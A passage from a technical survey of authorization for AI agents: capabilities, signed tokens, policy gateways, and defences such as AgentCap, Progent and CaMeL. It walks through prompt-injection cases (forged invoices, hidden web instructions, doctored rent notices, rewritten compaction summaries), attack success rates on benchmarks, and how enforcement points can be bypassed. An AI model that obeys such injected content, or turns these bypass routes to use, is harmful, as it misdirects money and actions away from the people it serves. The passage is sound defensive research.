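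*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) develops the object-capability model, the version of capability-based security that most researchers now have in mind. In this model, capabilities are the ordinary references between objects in a running program. An object can get a reference in only four ways, a rule Miller summarizes as "only connectivity begets connectivity". It can have the reference from the start, create the object that the reference points to, receive the reference from its own creator, or receive it in a message from an object that already has it.

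An access list works from the other end. The component that guards a resource keeps a list of identities and what each may do, and looks up the sender of every request. Both arrangements can record the same permissions:

| | Alder's ordering system | Birch's ordering system | Invoice folder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement agent | Order | Order | None |
| Invoice agent | None | None | Read |
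| Auditor | View | View | Read |

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent, though people often treat them that way because each column of the table is an access list and each row is a list of capabilities. The table shows permissions at one moment but leaves out how they change and how a request identifies a resource. With an access list, a program needs a separate name for the resource, and anyone can write down a name. The list also needs a name for every program that might make a request. In practice, access lists therefore name user accounts, which change slowly, so all of a user's programs share the same permissions. An orchestrator may start a dozen sub-agents in a minute, and Alder would have to add each of them to its list. Subramanian and Sengupta prefer capabilities for agents partly for this reason.

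A program that runs under a user's account usually has ambient authority, meaning it uses its permissions without selecting one. When it tries to open a file by name, the operating system checks whether the account has permission. Miller and colleagues compare this to a door that has no key and opens by itself for the right person.

### The confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described in 1988 how ambient authority had cost a company its billing records. The company, Tymshare, sold time on shared computers, and the events took place about eleven years earlier:

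1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Staff changed the compiler to collect usage statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.
3. The billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL.
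4. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The compiler had permission, so the system agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy for both the company and the customer. It had some authority from each and no way to keep the two sets of authority separate.

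The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler could reject every file in SYSX, but some people had good reasons to write there. It could reject only BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose whether to use the company's authority or the customer's. But some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and the command didn't cover permissions for things other than files. When Hardy last wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

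With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a reference to a file instead of its name. The compiler writes the debugging output through that reference and the statistics through its own reference to STAT. A customer without access to BILL has no reference to it to pass on. Hardy worked for the company behind KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system, so this conclusion suited his employer, but the failure follows from the five steps regardless of KeyKOS's merits.

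### The same failure with an invoice

An agent that pays invoices can fail in the same way. Suppose it receives the forged invoice that a sandbox couldn't stop, and its orchestrator holds the company's bank credential, which allows payments to any account. The model outputs a call to pay 180 dollars to the attacker's account. The orchestrator sends the payment with the credential, and the bank accepts it because the credential is genuine.

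The attacker had no authority over the company's money and supplied only an account number, much as Tymshare's customer supplied only a file name. An agent is easier to confuse than the compiler was, because the customer had to type the file name into the compiler's command, while an agent may pick up an account number from any document it reads or get one wrong on its own.

Common agent software does little by default to prevent this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the published code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The paper uses "capability gate" to mean a control on which tools the model can call, which differs from Hardy's use of "capability". All three products have such gates, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. A format check that only confirms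 an account number is text would also accept the attacker's account number. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output with a call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, and LangChain made the change.

These findings concern default settings, and a developer can add human approval or a separate check. Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine Stripe's remote service, which may have its own checks.

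Models do attempt such calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests on 27 models with hidden instructions that presented the dangerous action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind companies might use for high-volume work, attempted the unauthorised action in 60 per cent of trials on average. The 15 flagship models averaged 19 per cent, and one of them, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. One person wrote all the test cases, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the exact rates.

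Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that checks each call against rules the operator has written. The tool must be on a list, restricted arguments must have approved values, and the amount must be a number between zero and a ceiling. Certain actions also need a reference number to prevent repeats. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was told why each call was refused and could try again. An earlier version had let through an amount of "NaN" ("not a number") because it tested whether the amount was greater than the ceiling, and that test is always false for NaN.

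ScopeGate stops the forged invoice because the attacker's account isn't on the approved list. But ScopeGate is still an access list, and the tool pays with the company's standing credential, so the protection weakens when the list contains several accounts and the agent works for several people.

### A test for any envelope

An envelope is a capability in the form of a certificate if the authority comes with the request and names the resource. If the orchestrator instead looks up the agent's identity and then acts with its own standing credentials, the envelope is a signed access list, and an attacker can still trick the orchestrator into misusing those credentials. The signature doesn't determine which kind an envelope is, because the same signed text can be used either way.

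The difference is visible when the procurement agent works for two departments. The finance manager's envelope lets it buy from Alder and Birch with office money. The warehouse manager signs a second envelope that lets the agent buy only from Birch, with warehouse money. During the warehouse job, the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to order $180 of ink from Alder.

| | Signed access list | Capability as a certificate |
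| --- | --- | --- |
| What comes with the request | The agent's identity | The warehouse envelope and a proof of possession |
| How the enforcement point finds the authority | It searches all the envelopes issued to that agent | It reads the envelope that came with the request |
| What Alder accepts as authority to charge the company | The orchestrator's standing login | The envelope |
| Result | The order goes through on office money | Alder refuses the order |

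With the access list, the orchestrator accepts the order because both signatures are valid and the amount is within the finance manager's limits. But a web page that the agent read for the warehouse has led it to spend the office's money, which the warehouse manager had no authority to do. This is the same error as in the compiler example. With the capability, the request carries only the warehouse's authority, which doesn't include Alder.

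A system loses this advantage if the module that attaches envelopes tries each one until one works, because the ink order then goes out with the finance envelope. Miller and colleagues give the same warning about a person who tries every key on a ring. The module must instead attach the envelope of the job that produced the request. It can't do that reliably if one model handles both jobs in a single conversation, because nobody can tell which job's text led to the call. Using a separate agent for each job avoids this problem.

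Niyikiza acknowledges that an attacker can still steer an agent among the resources its token covers, and recommends making tokens as narrow as the task permits. For paying an invoice, the narrowest envelope would name a single account. The account number has to come from the company's own supplier records or from a person, because if the model copies it from the forged invoice into a new envelope, the attacker has still chosen where the money goes.

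An envelope also identifies its resource in text. Niyikiza leaves it to the tool to match the name "Alder Supplies" to an account or web address. If someone changes Alder's bank details in the company's supplier directory, a payment under a valid envelope for Alder will go to the wrong party. A reference in a program's memory points directly to the object, so there is no directory to alter.

### Memory references and certificates compared

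| | Object capability in memory | Signed envelope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | A program can pass a reference only to programs it can already reach | Anyone can copy the text, but using it requires the holder's key |
| Revocation | Immediate, if the lender arranged for it beforehand | By expiry, or by asking a service |
| Confinement | A program without outside references can't obtain any | The issuer can limit delegation but can't stop a holder from acting for others |
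| Offline checking | Works only inside one system that everyone trusts | Anyone with the issuer's public key can check it |
| Secrecy | The reference need not reveal who else has authority | Every recipient can read the terms of the whole chain |

Two of these rows have long been disputed. Critics have claimed that capability systems cannot revoke or confine access. Miller and colleagues reject both claims for object capabilities but accept them for a model they call "capabilities as keys", in which anyone can copy a key and pass it to anyone else. Their example of that model is SPKI, the certificate scheme in which a holder can sign over part of its authority. Envelopes belong to the same family as SPKI, so a defence of object capabilities doesn't automatically apply to them.

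The complaint about revocation is that nobody can remove a reference from a program that already has it. The reply is a method that Redell described in 1974. Suppose the procurement agent has a reference to Alder's ordering function and wants to lend it to a sub-agent. It creates two small linked objects, F and R:

```
sub-agent  →  F  →  R  →  Alder's ordering function
                    ↑
         procurement agent keeps R
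```

The sub-agent receives F, and any order it sends to F passes through R to Alder. To end the loan, the procurement agent tells R to stop forwarding, and R drops its reference to Alder. The critics are right that nobody has taken the reference back, because the sub-agent still has F, but F is now useless to the sub-agent and to anyone it has shared F with.

A company can copy this arrangement by issuing envelopes that work only at its own gateway, which forwards orders to Alder. The manager can then cut off an agent at once but gives up offline checking. Niyikiza regards this trade-off as inherent in the design. The gateway also has to pass the designation test, because a gateway that pays for every order with the same login could become a confused deputy.

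The argument about confinement goes back to Boebert in 1984. In a system with a secret level and a public level, secret programs may read public files but must not write to them, so that secrets can't leak. If a public program has a capability to write to a public file and stores it in that file, a secret program can read the file, get the capability and use it to write secrets where public programs can read them.

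Miller and colleagues reply that this leak is possible only if capabilities can go wherever data can. Nearly all capability systems keep the two apart, so a program allowed to read data from a file can't read capabilities from it. They cite a formal proof that a system with separate controls on data and capabilities can prevent the leak.

That reply doesn't work for envelopes, which are data and can be sent anywhere text can. Proof of possession is a partial defence, since the secret program can't use a copied envelope without the public program's private key. But the public program could derive a new envelope for the secret program's key and leave that in the file. The issuer can prevent this by forbidding delegation. Even then, a holder can place orders on behalf of any agent that can send it a message. A company that needs to confine an agent therefore has to control its envelopes and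 also use the sandbox to control its communications.

Jerry Leichter objected that *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller and colleagues, "cheats a bit" by answering complaints with extensions to the model. Frantz (2015), who quotes the objection in a mailing-list message of the same title, conceded only that the paper had an "overtone of annoyance". Leichter has a point about confinement, where the answer depends on a feature that the system's designers must add. His point is weaker for revocation, because F and R are ordinary objects and need no extension. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, explain the disagreement by noting that the supposed proofs of impossibility consider only who has access to what. The proofs leave out how the programs behave, and a forwarder works entirely through its behaviour.

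Certificates have the clear advantage when two organisations share no runtime, because Alder cannot use a reference held in the memory of the company's server. However, certificates sacrifice some privacy. Niyikiza warns that recipients can read the chain and also link requests made with the same key.

### Capabilities in agent software

References have their own advantages inside a single system, and some designers now give agents capabilities of this older kind. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly. These programs can use files, network connections and commands only through capabilities. The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use, and it rejects a program that breaks the rules before any of it runs. The work also appeared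 under the title *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*.

The compiler can enforce a time limit on access without a clock. In this simplified example, `fs` is a capability to read a folder, valid only inside the block that follows it:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/invoices"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("alder.txt").read()   // rejected: "fs" would outlive the block
```

The agent tries to return a function that would read the file later. The compiler rejects the function because it still contains `fs`.

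TACIT also wraps secret data in a container. The agent may process the contents only with code that holds no capabilities at all:

```
val prices = readClassified("supplier_prices.txt")
prices.map(text => text.length)                   // accepted
prices.map(text => { report.write(text); text })  // rejected: uses "report"
```

The second line computes something from the secret, and the result stays in a container, while the third would copy the secret into a report. A list of tools that permits both reading and writing can't express this difference. CaMeL, an earlier system, addresses the same problem by tracking labels on data while a program runs.

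Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models. In 120 of them, an ordinary task came with a hidden instruction, and in the other 11 the user asked for the secrets. Neither model leaked anything with the container. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, mostly when the user asked for them. A correct compiler should prevent every leak, so the more informative result is that the agents could still work under the restrictions, completing 99 and 90 per cent of the ordinary tasks. On a separate customer service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they used normal tool calls. On a software repair benchmark, the one model tested fell from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent.

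The guarantee doesn't cover outside programs that the agent starts, because the compiler can't track what they do. An agent could also leak information through timing, by making a calculation take longer when a secret has a certain value. The guarantee holds only if the compiler, the capability library and the software that runs the code all work correctly.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) attaches a purpose, permitted operations and permitted destinations to each grant of authority, and lets delegation narrow all three. It also proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to an authorised destination that outsiders can see. For example, an agent that may post to a public web page can hide a secret in the wording of its posts. The paper therefore calls for content checks as well as capabilities.

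Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, applies capabilities to agents that change themselves by writing new tools, saving skills or starting copies. Such an agent could write a tool called `pay_invoice`, and the tool would then appear among the actions it can request. In Agent libOS, that gives it no new authority over the bank. The runtime admits an operation only if every part of this rule holds:

live ∧ capability ∧ task ceiling ∧ (policy or approval) ∧ budget ∧ primitive

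The process must be running and have a capability for the resource. The operation must also be within the limits of the current task, comply with policy or have a person's approval, and fit the budget. Finally, the operation must go through one of the runtime's built-in functions for accessing resources. All of these conditions must hold, so an agent that lacks the capability can't proceed even with a person's approval.

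Zhang's capabilities have much the same fields as an envelope, including an issuer, a holder, constraints, an expiry time and a record of delegation. But as Zhang writes the rule, the runtime searches all the capabilities a process holds for a suitable one. The request doesn't have to name one, so by the designation test Zhang's design is closer to an access list for each process than to Hardy's references. If the office and warehouse jobs ran as separate processes, the runtime would refuse the ink order. A single process that held both departments' capabilities could still spend the wrong department's money, unless its task ceiling prevented it.

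In Zhang's main evaluation, all 33 test tasks succeeded, with no unauthorised effects or wrongful refusals. All 12 full workflow runs with a real model were also safe and successful. Zhang presents these as results for the tested configuration, and they don't establish how often the system would fail elsewhere.

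## How well do these checks work when the agent is manipulated or mistaken?

This section assumes that the finance manager's key is safe and the enforcement point works as designed, so only the agent can go wrong. Researchers mostly study this case with prompt injection, because they can plant an instruction and count how often the agent carries it out. Two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, supply most of the evidence, but neither measures the harm from mistakes an agent makes without being manipulated.

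### What the benchmarks count

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark on which Palumbo and colleagues later tested FORGE. It simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has a set of ordinary user requests and a set of attacker goals. In one bank example, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The benchmark pairs each request with each goal and hides the attacker's instruction in something the agent reads while carrying out the request. The original release had 97 user requests and 629 pairs, and a later version has 949 pairs.

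Ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes afterwards, because a language model acting as judge might fall for the same injection. It produces three measures:

- Attack success is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- Clean utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task despite the attack.

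*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one, the user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and one of the reviews tells the agent to book an appointment. The test starts just after the agent receives the poisoned review and records what the agent does next. An attempt to steal private data counts as a success only if the agent both retrieves the data and sends it on. These cases are simpler than AgentDojo's because the agent never has to complete a long job with working tools.

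### AgentCap on both benchmarks

*AGENTCAP* describes a system in which the agent must request a token before every tool call and declare an intent from a fixed list, such as "pay bill". A policy engine checks the request and, if it passes, signs a token for that action. In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A gateway checks the token and forwards the call to the tool.

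All figures below are percentages, except the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with it | Utility under attack without it | Utility under attack with it | Fall in clean utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63 | 5.09 | 73.61 | 74.88 | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23 | 0.00 | 75.68 | 75.04 | 7.2 |
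| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24 | 8.63 | 74.10 | 69.92 | 3.9 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95 | 0.00 | 72.96 | 69.92 | 2.0 |

On AgentDojo, clean utility falls by three of the 97 tasks with GPT-4o and by seven with GPT-5.4. Each setting ran only once, so a difference of three tasks may be due to chance.

For GPT-4o on AgentDojo without AgentCap, the attack success rate and utility under attack add up to 119 per cent, so the agent did both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 19 per cent of cases. A user who checked only the bill would have noticed nothing wrong in those cases.

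### Where an argument came from

The signature on the token probably explains little of this result. Nobody in the benchmarks tries to forge a token, and the policy engine signs whatever passes its checks, so the checks determine the outcome. One of these checks concerns where arguments come from.

Suppose the agent reads a bank transaction whose description contains a hidden instruction to pay an attacker. The model calls the payment tool and declares the intent "pay bill". Both the tool and the intent are permitted, so a simple token for payments would allow the call. AgentCap's policy also marks the recipient as a protected argument and the description field as untrusted. The policy engine records where each value appeared, and it refuses the call because the attacker's account appeared only in the untrusted field. If the user's request had also named that account, the payment would have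 gone through.

Kodathala found something similar with the aiAuthZ gateway on 20 banking pairs from AgentDojo. The blocking depended on a list of known payees, and any deterministic check with the same list would have stopped the same calls. Two models from 2026 resisted all 20 attacks with no defence, so the gateway could do little to improve their results.

The origin check works poorly for bills when the account number appears only in the bill. A policy that labels the bill untrusted blocks the genuine payment, but labeling it trusted would let a forged bill through. Someone has to decide in advance which fields to trust.

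With GPT-4o, about one attack in 20 still succeeded on AgentDojo and one in 12 on InjecAgent. Some of these attacks only involved getting the agent to write something in its reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a tool argument that the policy didn't protect, or delivered the attacker's value through a field that nobody had labelled untrusted. In these last two cases, the gateway correctly enforced a faulty policy.

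Refusals can also block later legitimate actions. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8. A refused call cuts the score by 30 per cent, and a normal action closes 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1. The sample banking policy requires 0.8 for payments, so one refusal would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could pay anyone. An attacker who can't steal the money could still stop the user from paying bills by triggering a refusal. Utility under attack hardly fell on AgentDojo, so either this is rare or the tests used less strict settings.

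AgentCap's designers wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand and froze them before the tests. No rule matches the wording of a particular attack, which makes the results more credible. But they worked from the benchmark's list of user tasks, so they knew which jobs the agent would have to do, which a company's staff rarely know. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

The designers also left adaptive attackers to future work. These attackers change their text until it succeeds. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built one that learns only whether each attempt succeeded. One detector had stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacker succeeded against it in 28 per cent of cases. Defences that restrict actions did better than those that try to recognise attacks. That is encouraging for AgentCap, which also restricts actions,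 but AgentCap came out after the study and was not among the ten defences tested.

### Progent and CaMeL

Writing a policy by hand for every job takes a lot of work. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy from the user's request, and ordinary code checks each call against it. Suppose the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email says. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy that allows reading mail and posting to Slack.

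A solver then compares the two policies. The new one takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the old one blocks, which is the condition Niyikiza sets for a child envelope. Any other change needs approval, so an injected email can fool the model into proposing a wider policy but can't put that policy into effect by itself.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, even when every policy expansion was approved automatically. The initial policy without updates reduced it to 2.5 per cent. On GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker weakened four of five strong defences but not Progent.

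*AGENTCAP* compares AgentCap with Progent on the same 949 pairs with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded about equally often against both systems, but clean utility was 68.04 per cent for Progent and 78.35 per cent for AgentCap. The gap was wider under attack, at 59.64 and 74.88 per cent. Progent's model often restricted an argument to values it predicted from the request, so legitimate calls with other values failed. Shi and colleagues, however, report that Progent preserves utility. AgentCap's designers ran the comparison, and part of the gap reflects human preparation because their system had hand-written policies for known tasks.

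CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others designed in 2025, doesn't let the planning model read untrusted text at all. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the job.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a value from an untrusted document, a separate model extracts it. That model can't send instructions back to the planner.
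4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call.

An injected document therefore can't add a step to CaMeL's plan, but it can still supply a false account number, so CaMeL also needs the labels that track where data came from. AgentCap has a similar check on origins but lets one model read everything and propose any call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL can refuse to email secrets because of where they came from, even if a sandbox permits outgoing email.

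Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and makes it less useful. Planning in advance also works poorly for some tasks, such as "Do whatever Alice's email says", which gives the planner almost nothing to plan.

### A perfect score on 174 cases

Rajagopalan and Rao's policy language, MAPL, combines policies by intersection. They claim "100% recall with zero false positives" for their system over 174 test cases, where recall is the share of attacks caught.

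The system's designers wrote the test cases themselves. The set contains 11 attack patterns in 18 variants, and the remaining cases repeat these across different agent frameworks and settings. A perfect score is good evidence that the system behaves consistently across frameworks, but much weaker evidence that it would stop attacks its designers didn't think of. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, the company whose technology the paper presents.

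The accompanying proofs rest on three assumptions:

- Attackers can't forge signatures without the private key.
- The services that store keys, policies and logs are trustworthy.
- The enforcement code runs correctly and attackers can't bypass it.

These assumptions are reasonable when only the agent misbehaves. But the user has to supply the policy, and the proofs show only that calls that break it are blocked. In the paper's main example, an injected document contains an instruction to read `credentials.db`, and a rule against file names containing "credential" blocks the call. A password saved in `notes.txt` would need another rule. Without one, reading the file would not break the policy, and the theorem would still hold.

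The claim of zero false positives needs similar care. AgentCap and Progent both lost some legitimate work when tested on tasks that others had written. Rajagopalan and Rao also say their system covers nine of the ten risks on an industry list, but that coverage relies partly on optional checks that their guarantee excludes.

### Misuse within the limits

The main objection to envelopes is that they don't stop harmful calls that break no rule. An envelope limits an agent's actions, but it can't ensure that the agent pursues the right goals or interprets its task correctly.

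In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), agents from AgentDojo run on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, with access only to the functions their task needs. Manipulated agents tried to call other functions 2,095 times, and the kernel refused every call. Blocking such calls is the easier part of the problem. The restriction does not stop an attack that needs only the functions the agent already has.

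Two of the travel attacks in AgentDojo steer the agent towards a legitimate hotel that it is allowed to book but that isn't the one the user would want. Shi and colleagues excluded both from their tests because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within the authority a task requires. They also argue that a person reading the same doctored information would be fooled, which may be true, but the user would still get the wrong hotel.

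Declaring an intent doesn't help when the agent is manipulated or mistaken, because the model supplies the declaration. A manipulated agent can give the attacker's payment the same "pay bill" label as a genuine one. *AGENTCAP* acknowledges this and uses the declared intent only to tie each token to one permitted purpose.

An agent can also repeat a permitted action. AgentCap's payment token covers a single call, but none of the seven conditions for issuing a token depends on how many were issued before. Under those rules, a confused agent could ask for another token and pay the same bill twice. Preventing this requires a ledger or a reference number for each payment.

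The origin check also misses accidental mix-ups. If the user gives the agent account numbers for Alder and Birch and the agent swaps them, both payments pass because both numbers come from trusted text.

The usual response is to write narrower envelopes, such as one that permits a single payment to a single account. Narrower envelopes also block some legitimate work, as Progent's restricted arguments do. And nobody can write a narrow envelope in advance for a job in which the user leaves the choice of action to whatever a document says. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often on these jobs.

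Another defense is to forbid combinations of permissions, such as reading customer records and sending email. AgentCap refuses a token that would complete a forbidden pair within one session. The list of pairs can contain mistakes. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, an automatic analysis found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another excluded. The policy engine must also keep a record of tokens after they expire, or an agent could read the records, wait 30 seconds for the token to expire, and then email them. AgentCap does not yet track data that an agent carries from one session to the next.

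The remaining option is to have a person review the initial policy and every expansion, which reduced the attack success rate against Progent to zero. Only 6 per cent of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have few to read. But the test assumed an ideal reviewer with strong security awareness, who never allows payments to arbitrary recipients and always rejects a malicious address. The 1.0 per cent figure comes from approving everything, which is closer to what a busy person might do. Human review also can't correct a hotel booking if the reviewer sees the same false information as the agent.

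### When a summary replaces the user's words

A model that writes the limits needs to know what the user asked for, and that information can become unreliable in long sessions. Models can read only a certain amount of text at once, so when a conversation approaches that length, the orchestrator has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from the summary.

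*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the software inserted the summary as if it were a message from the user. Progent takes the latest user message as the user's request, so after a compaction it would derive its policy from a summary that a model wrote.

The researchers tested the consequences with a rent payment:

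1. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. An attacker has written the notice, which states a different account number as plain information, with no instruction to the agent.
3. The session compacts, and the summary records both accounts.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

Policies that GPT-4o wrote from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91 per cent), and those that GPT-5.5 wrote from it did so in 189 of 320 (59 per cent). Neither model's policies allowed the payment when written from the user's own words. An agent acting on a policy written from the summary paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

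The summarising models flagged the notice when it contained an injected instruction, and the resulting policies excluded the attacker's account in nearly every case. The models had nothing to flag when the notice gave an account number without an injected instruction.

The released version of Progent avoids this failure because it derives its policy once per session. Fei and colleagues changed it to derive a new policy for each request because, with the frozen policy, agents completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions. After the change, they did so in 41 of 60.

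They also prove that better summaries can't fully solve the problem. Let p_L be the probability that the policy allows payment to the account in a notice that the real landlord wrote, and p_A the same probability when an attacker wrote it. For any system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 if they look exactly alike to 1 if they never overlap. If the attacker copies the landlord's style perfectly, TV is 0, and the system must allow the forged account as often as the genuine one. To refuse every forgery, it would have to refuse every genuine notice too.

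The remedy is to keep a record of who wrote what. Fei and colleagues attach a keyed hash to each user message when it arrives. At compaction, trusted code copies those messages word for word and signs the complete, ordered list. The policy-writing model receives only that list, while the agent can still read the summary. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets an empty policy that permits nothing.

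In 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions, seven attacks succeeded after compaction without this protection, and none succeeded with it while the agent read the summary. With the protection, the agent completed 13 or 19 of the 40 tasks, depending on where the summary appeared, compared with 27 when the session had not been compacted. Most of that loss comes from compaction itself, since the agent completed only 9 or 18 tasks without the protection.

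In October 2026, OpenAI made a related change to the Codex reviewer that judges risky actions, which now treats summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues rewrote saved summaries to claim that the user had requested a payment to the attacker. The older version of the reviewer approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the newer one approved none. CaMeL, which ties authority to labelled values, also held up fairly well, with 3 successful attacks in 36 sessions after compaction.

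An envelope that the finance manager signs at the start of a job is safe from this failure because no later summary can change it. A server that drafts envelopes from the conversation and signs them automatically would reproduce the failure, even though every signature would be valid. The protection also ends when the user defers to a document. If the user says "pay whatever account the notice gives", the user's words no longer determine who should receive the money, so the agent needs some proof that the landlord wrote the notice.

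## What protection remains if the orchestrator is compromised?

An attacker may take over the orchestrator as well as the model's output. Orchestrators load plug-ins and libraries from many authors, and one malicious update can run with all the orchestrator's permissions. The damage then depends on which keys and passwords the orchestrator holds and on where the envelope check runs.

### Five compromises

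An attacker can gain control of any of these, alone or together:

- The model's output. The attacker chooses the tool calls, but ordinary code still handles them.
- A holder's key. The attacker has a copy of the agent's private key and of its envelope.
- The orchestrator process. The attacker can read its memory, change what the model reads and use every credential it holds.
- The enforcement point. The attacker decides which actions pass.
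- The issuer's key. The attacker can sign new envelopes as the finance manager.

The table shows how much protection remains for each place the check can run, when the procurement agent has spent 330 of its 500 dollars. If the orchestrator runs the check, it also holds the company's logins for Alder and Birch. If a separate gateway runs it, only the gateway holds those logins. If the suppliers run it, they reject any order without a valid envelope. In the last two cases, a compromised orchestrator can use only the agent's key.

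| Compromised | Check in the orchestrator | Check in a separate gateway | Check at each supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's output | 170 dollars of unwanted goods | 170 dollars of unwanted goods | 170 dollars of unwanted goods |
| Holder's key | Little, because suppliers don't accept it | 170 dollars, if the thief can reach the gateway | 170 dollars, from any machine |
| Orchestrator process | Everything the supplier logins allow | 170 dollars, false reports and undone work | 170 dollars, false reports and undone work |
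| Enforcement point | Everything the supplier logins allow | Everything the logins allow, for every agent that uses the gateway | Any order at that supplier, but none at the other |
| Issuer's key | Orders of any size, if a forged envelope reaches the orchestrator | Orders of any size, if a forged envelope reaches the gateway | Orders of any size at every supplier that trusts the key |

The 170 dollars in the last column applies only if the suppliers share a balance or have separate shares of the budget. If each supplier applies the 500-dollar limit only to its own sales, an attacker can spend 670 dollars instead. The manager can prevent this by signing one envelope for 300 dollars at Alder and another for 200 dollars at Birch. The orchestrator shouldn't divide the budget, because a compromised orchestrator could give both suppliers the full amount.

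A drawback of checking at the suppliers is that it makes a stolen agent key more dangerous. The key is nearly useless to a thief if only the orchestrator's own code uses it, but it works from anywhere once outside companies accept it.

### The office job after a takeover

If the orchestrator holds the supplier logins, an attacker who controls it can bypass the envelope without forging its signature or editing it. For example, an attacker who takes over the orchestrator through a compromised plug-in could use the plug-in to order $5,000 worth of printers from Alder without ever calling the function that checks orders against the envelope.

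If the orchestrator has only the agent's key and Alder checks the envelope, that order fails, and so does one for 171 dollars, but an order for 170 dollars goes through. Alder refuses orders that name a delivery address and ships to the address on the company's account, so the attacker can waste the money but would find it hard to steal the goods.

The attacker can also do harm that needs no permission from Alder. The orchestrator supplies everything the model reads, so the attacker can make the model believe that an order failed or a supplier has closed. The attacker can also write a false log, or discard the model's orders so that the office runs out of toner.

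Delegation lets the attacker keep access after the company removes the plug-in. The attacker uses the agent's key to sign a child envelope for a key on the attacker's own machine. The child envelope satisfies all six of Niyikiza's chain rules, so if the company rebuilds the orchestrator at five, the attacker can still spend the remaining money until nine the next morning. To stop this, the company has to withdraw the parent envelope and everything derived from it, and the suppliers have to check for withdrawals. A manager whose job needs no sub-agents can avoid the problem by forbidding delegation.

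### What published designs take for granted

Most designs place the enforcement point and the policy store inside the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Niyikiza lists a compromised issuer and a compromised enforcement point among the threats that Attenuating Authorization Tokens do not mitigate. An enforcement point that skips its checks provides "no security guarantee regardless of the token format".

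Rajagopalan and Rao run their checks inside the agent framework, and their proofs assume that services are trustworthy and that nobody can bypass the checks. They compare bypassing the checks to compromising an operating system's kernel and leave it out of scope. They say that if someone does bypass a local check, the remote side still verifies the call. But this fallback exists only where the remote side runs their software, and an ordinary supplier's website doesn't.

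*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a host program that verifies a signed statement from an MCP tool server before using any of its tools. The program locks its list of trusted keys after start-up, so an injected instruction can't add a key. The host is part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker who controls it is outside the threat model.

These boundaries are sensible for work on prompt injection, but they mean that a proof or a perfect test score for such a design gives no assurance about the office job once the plug-in is running.

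### Moving the check and the key

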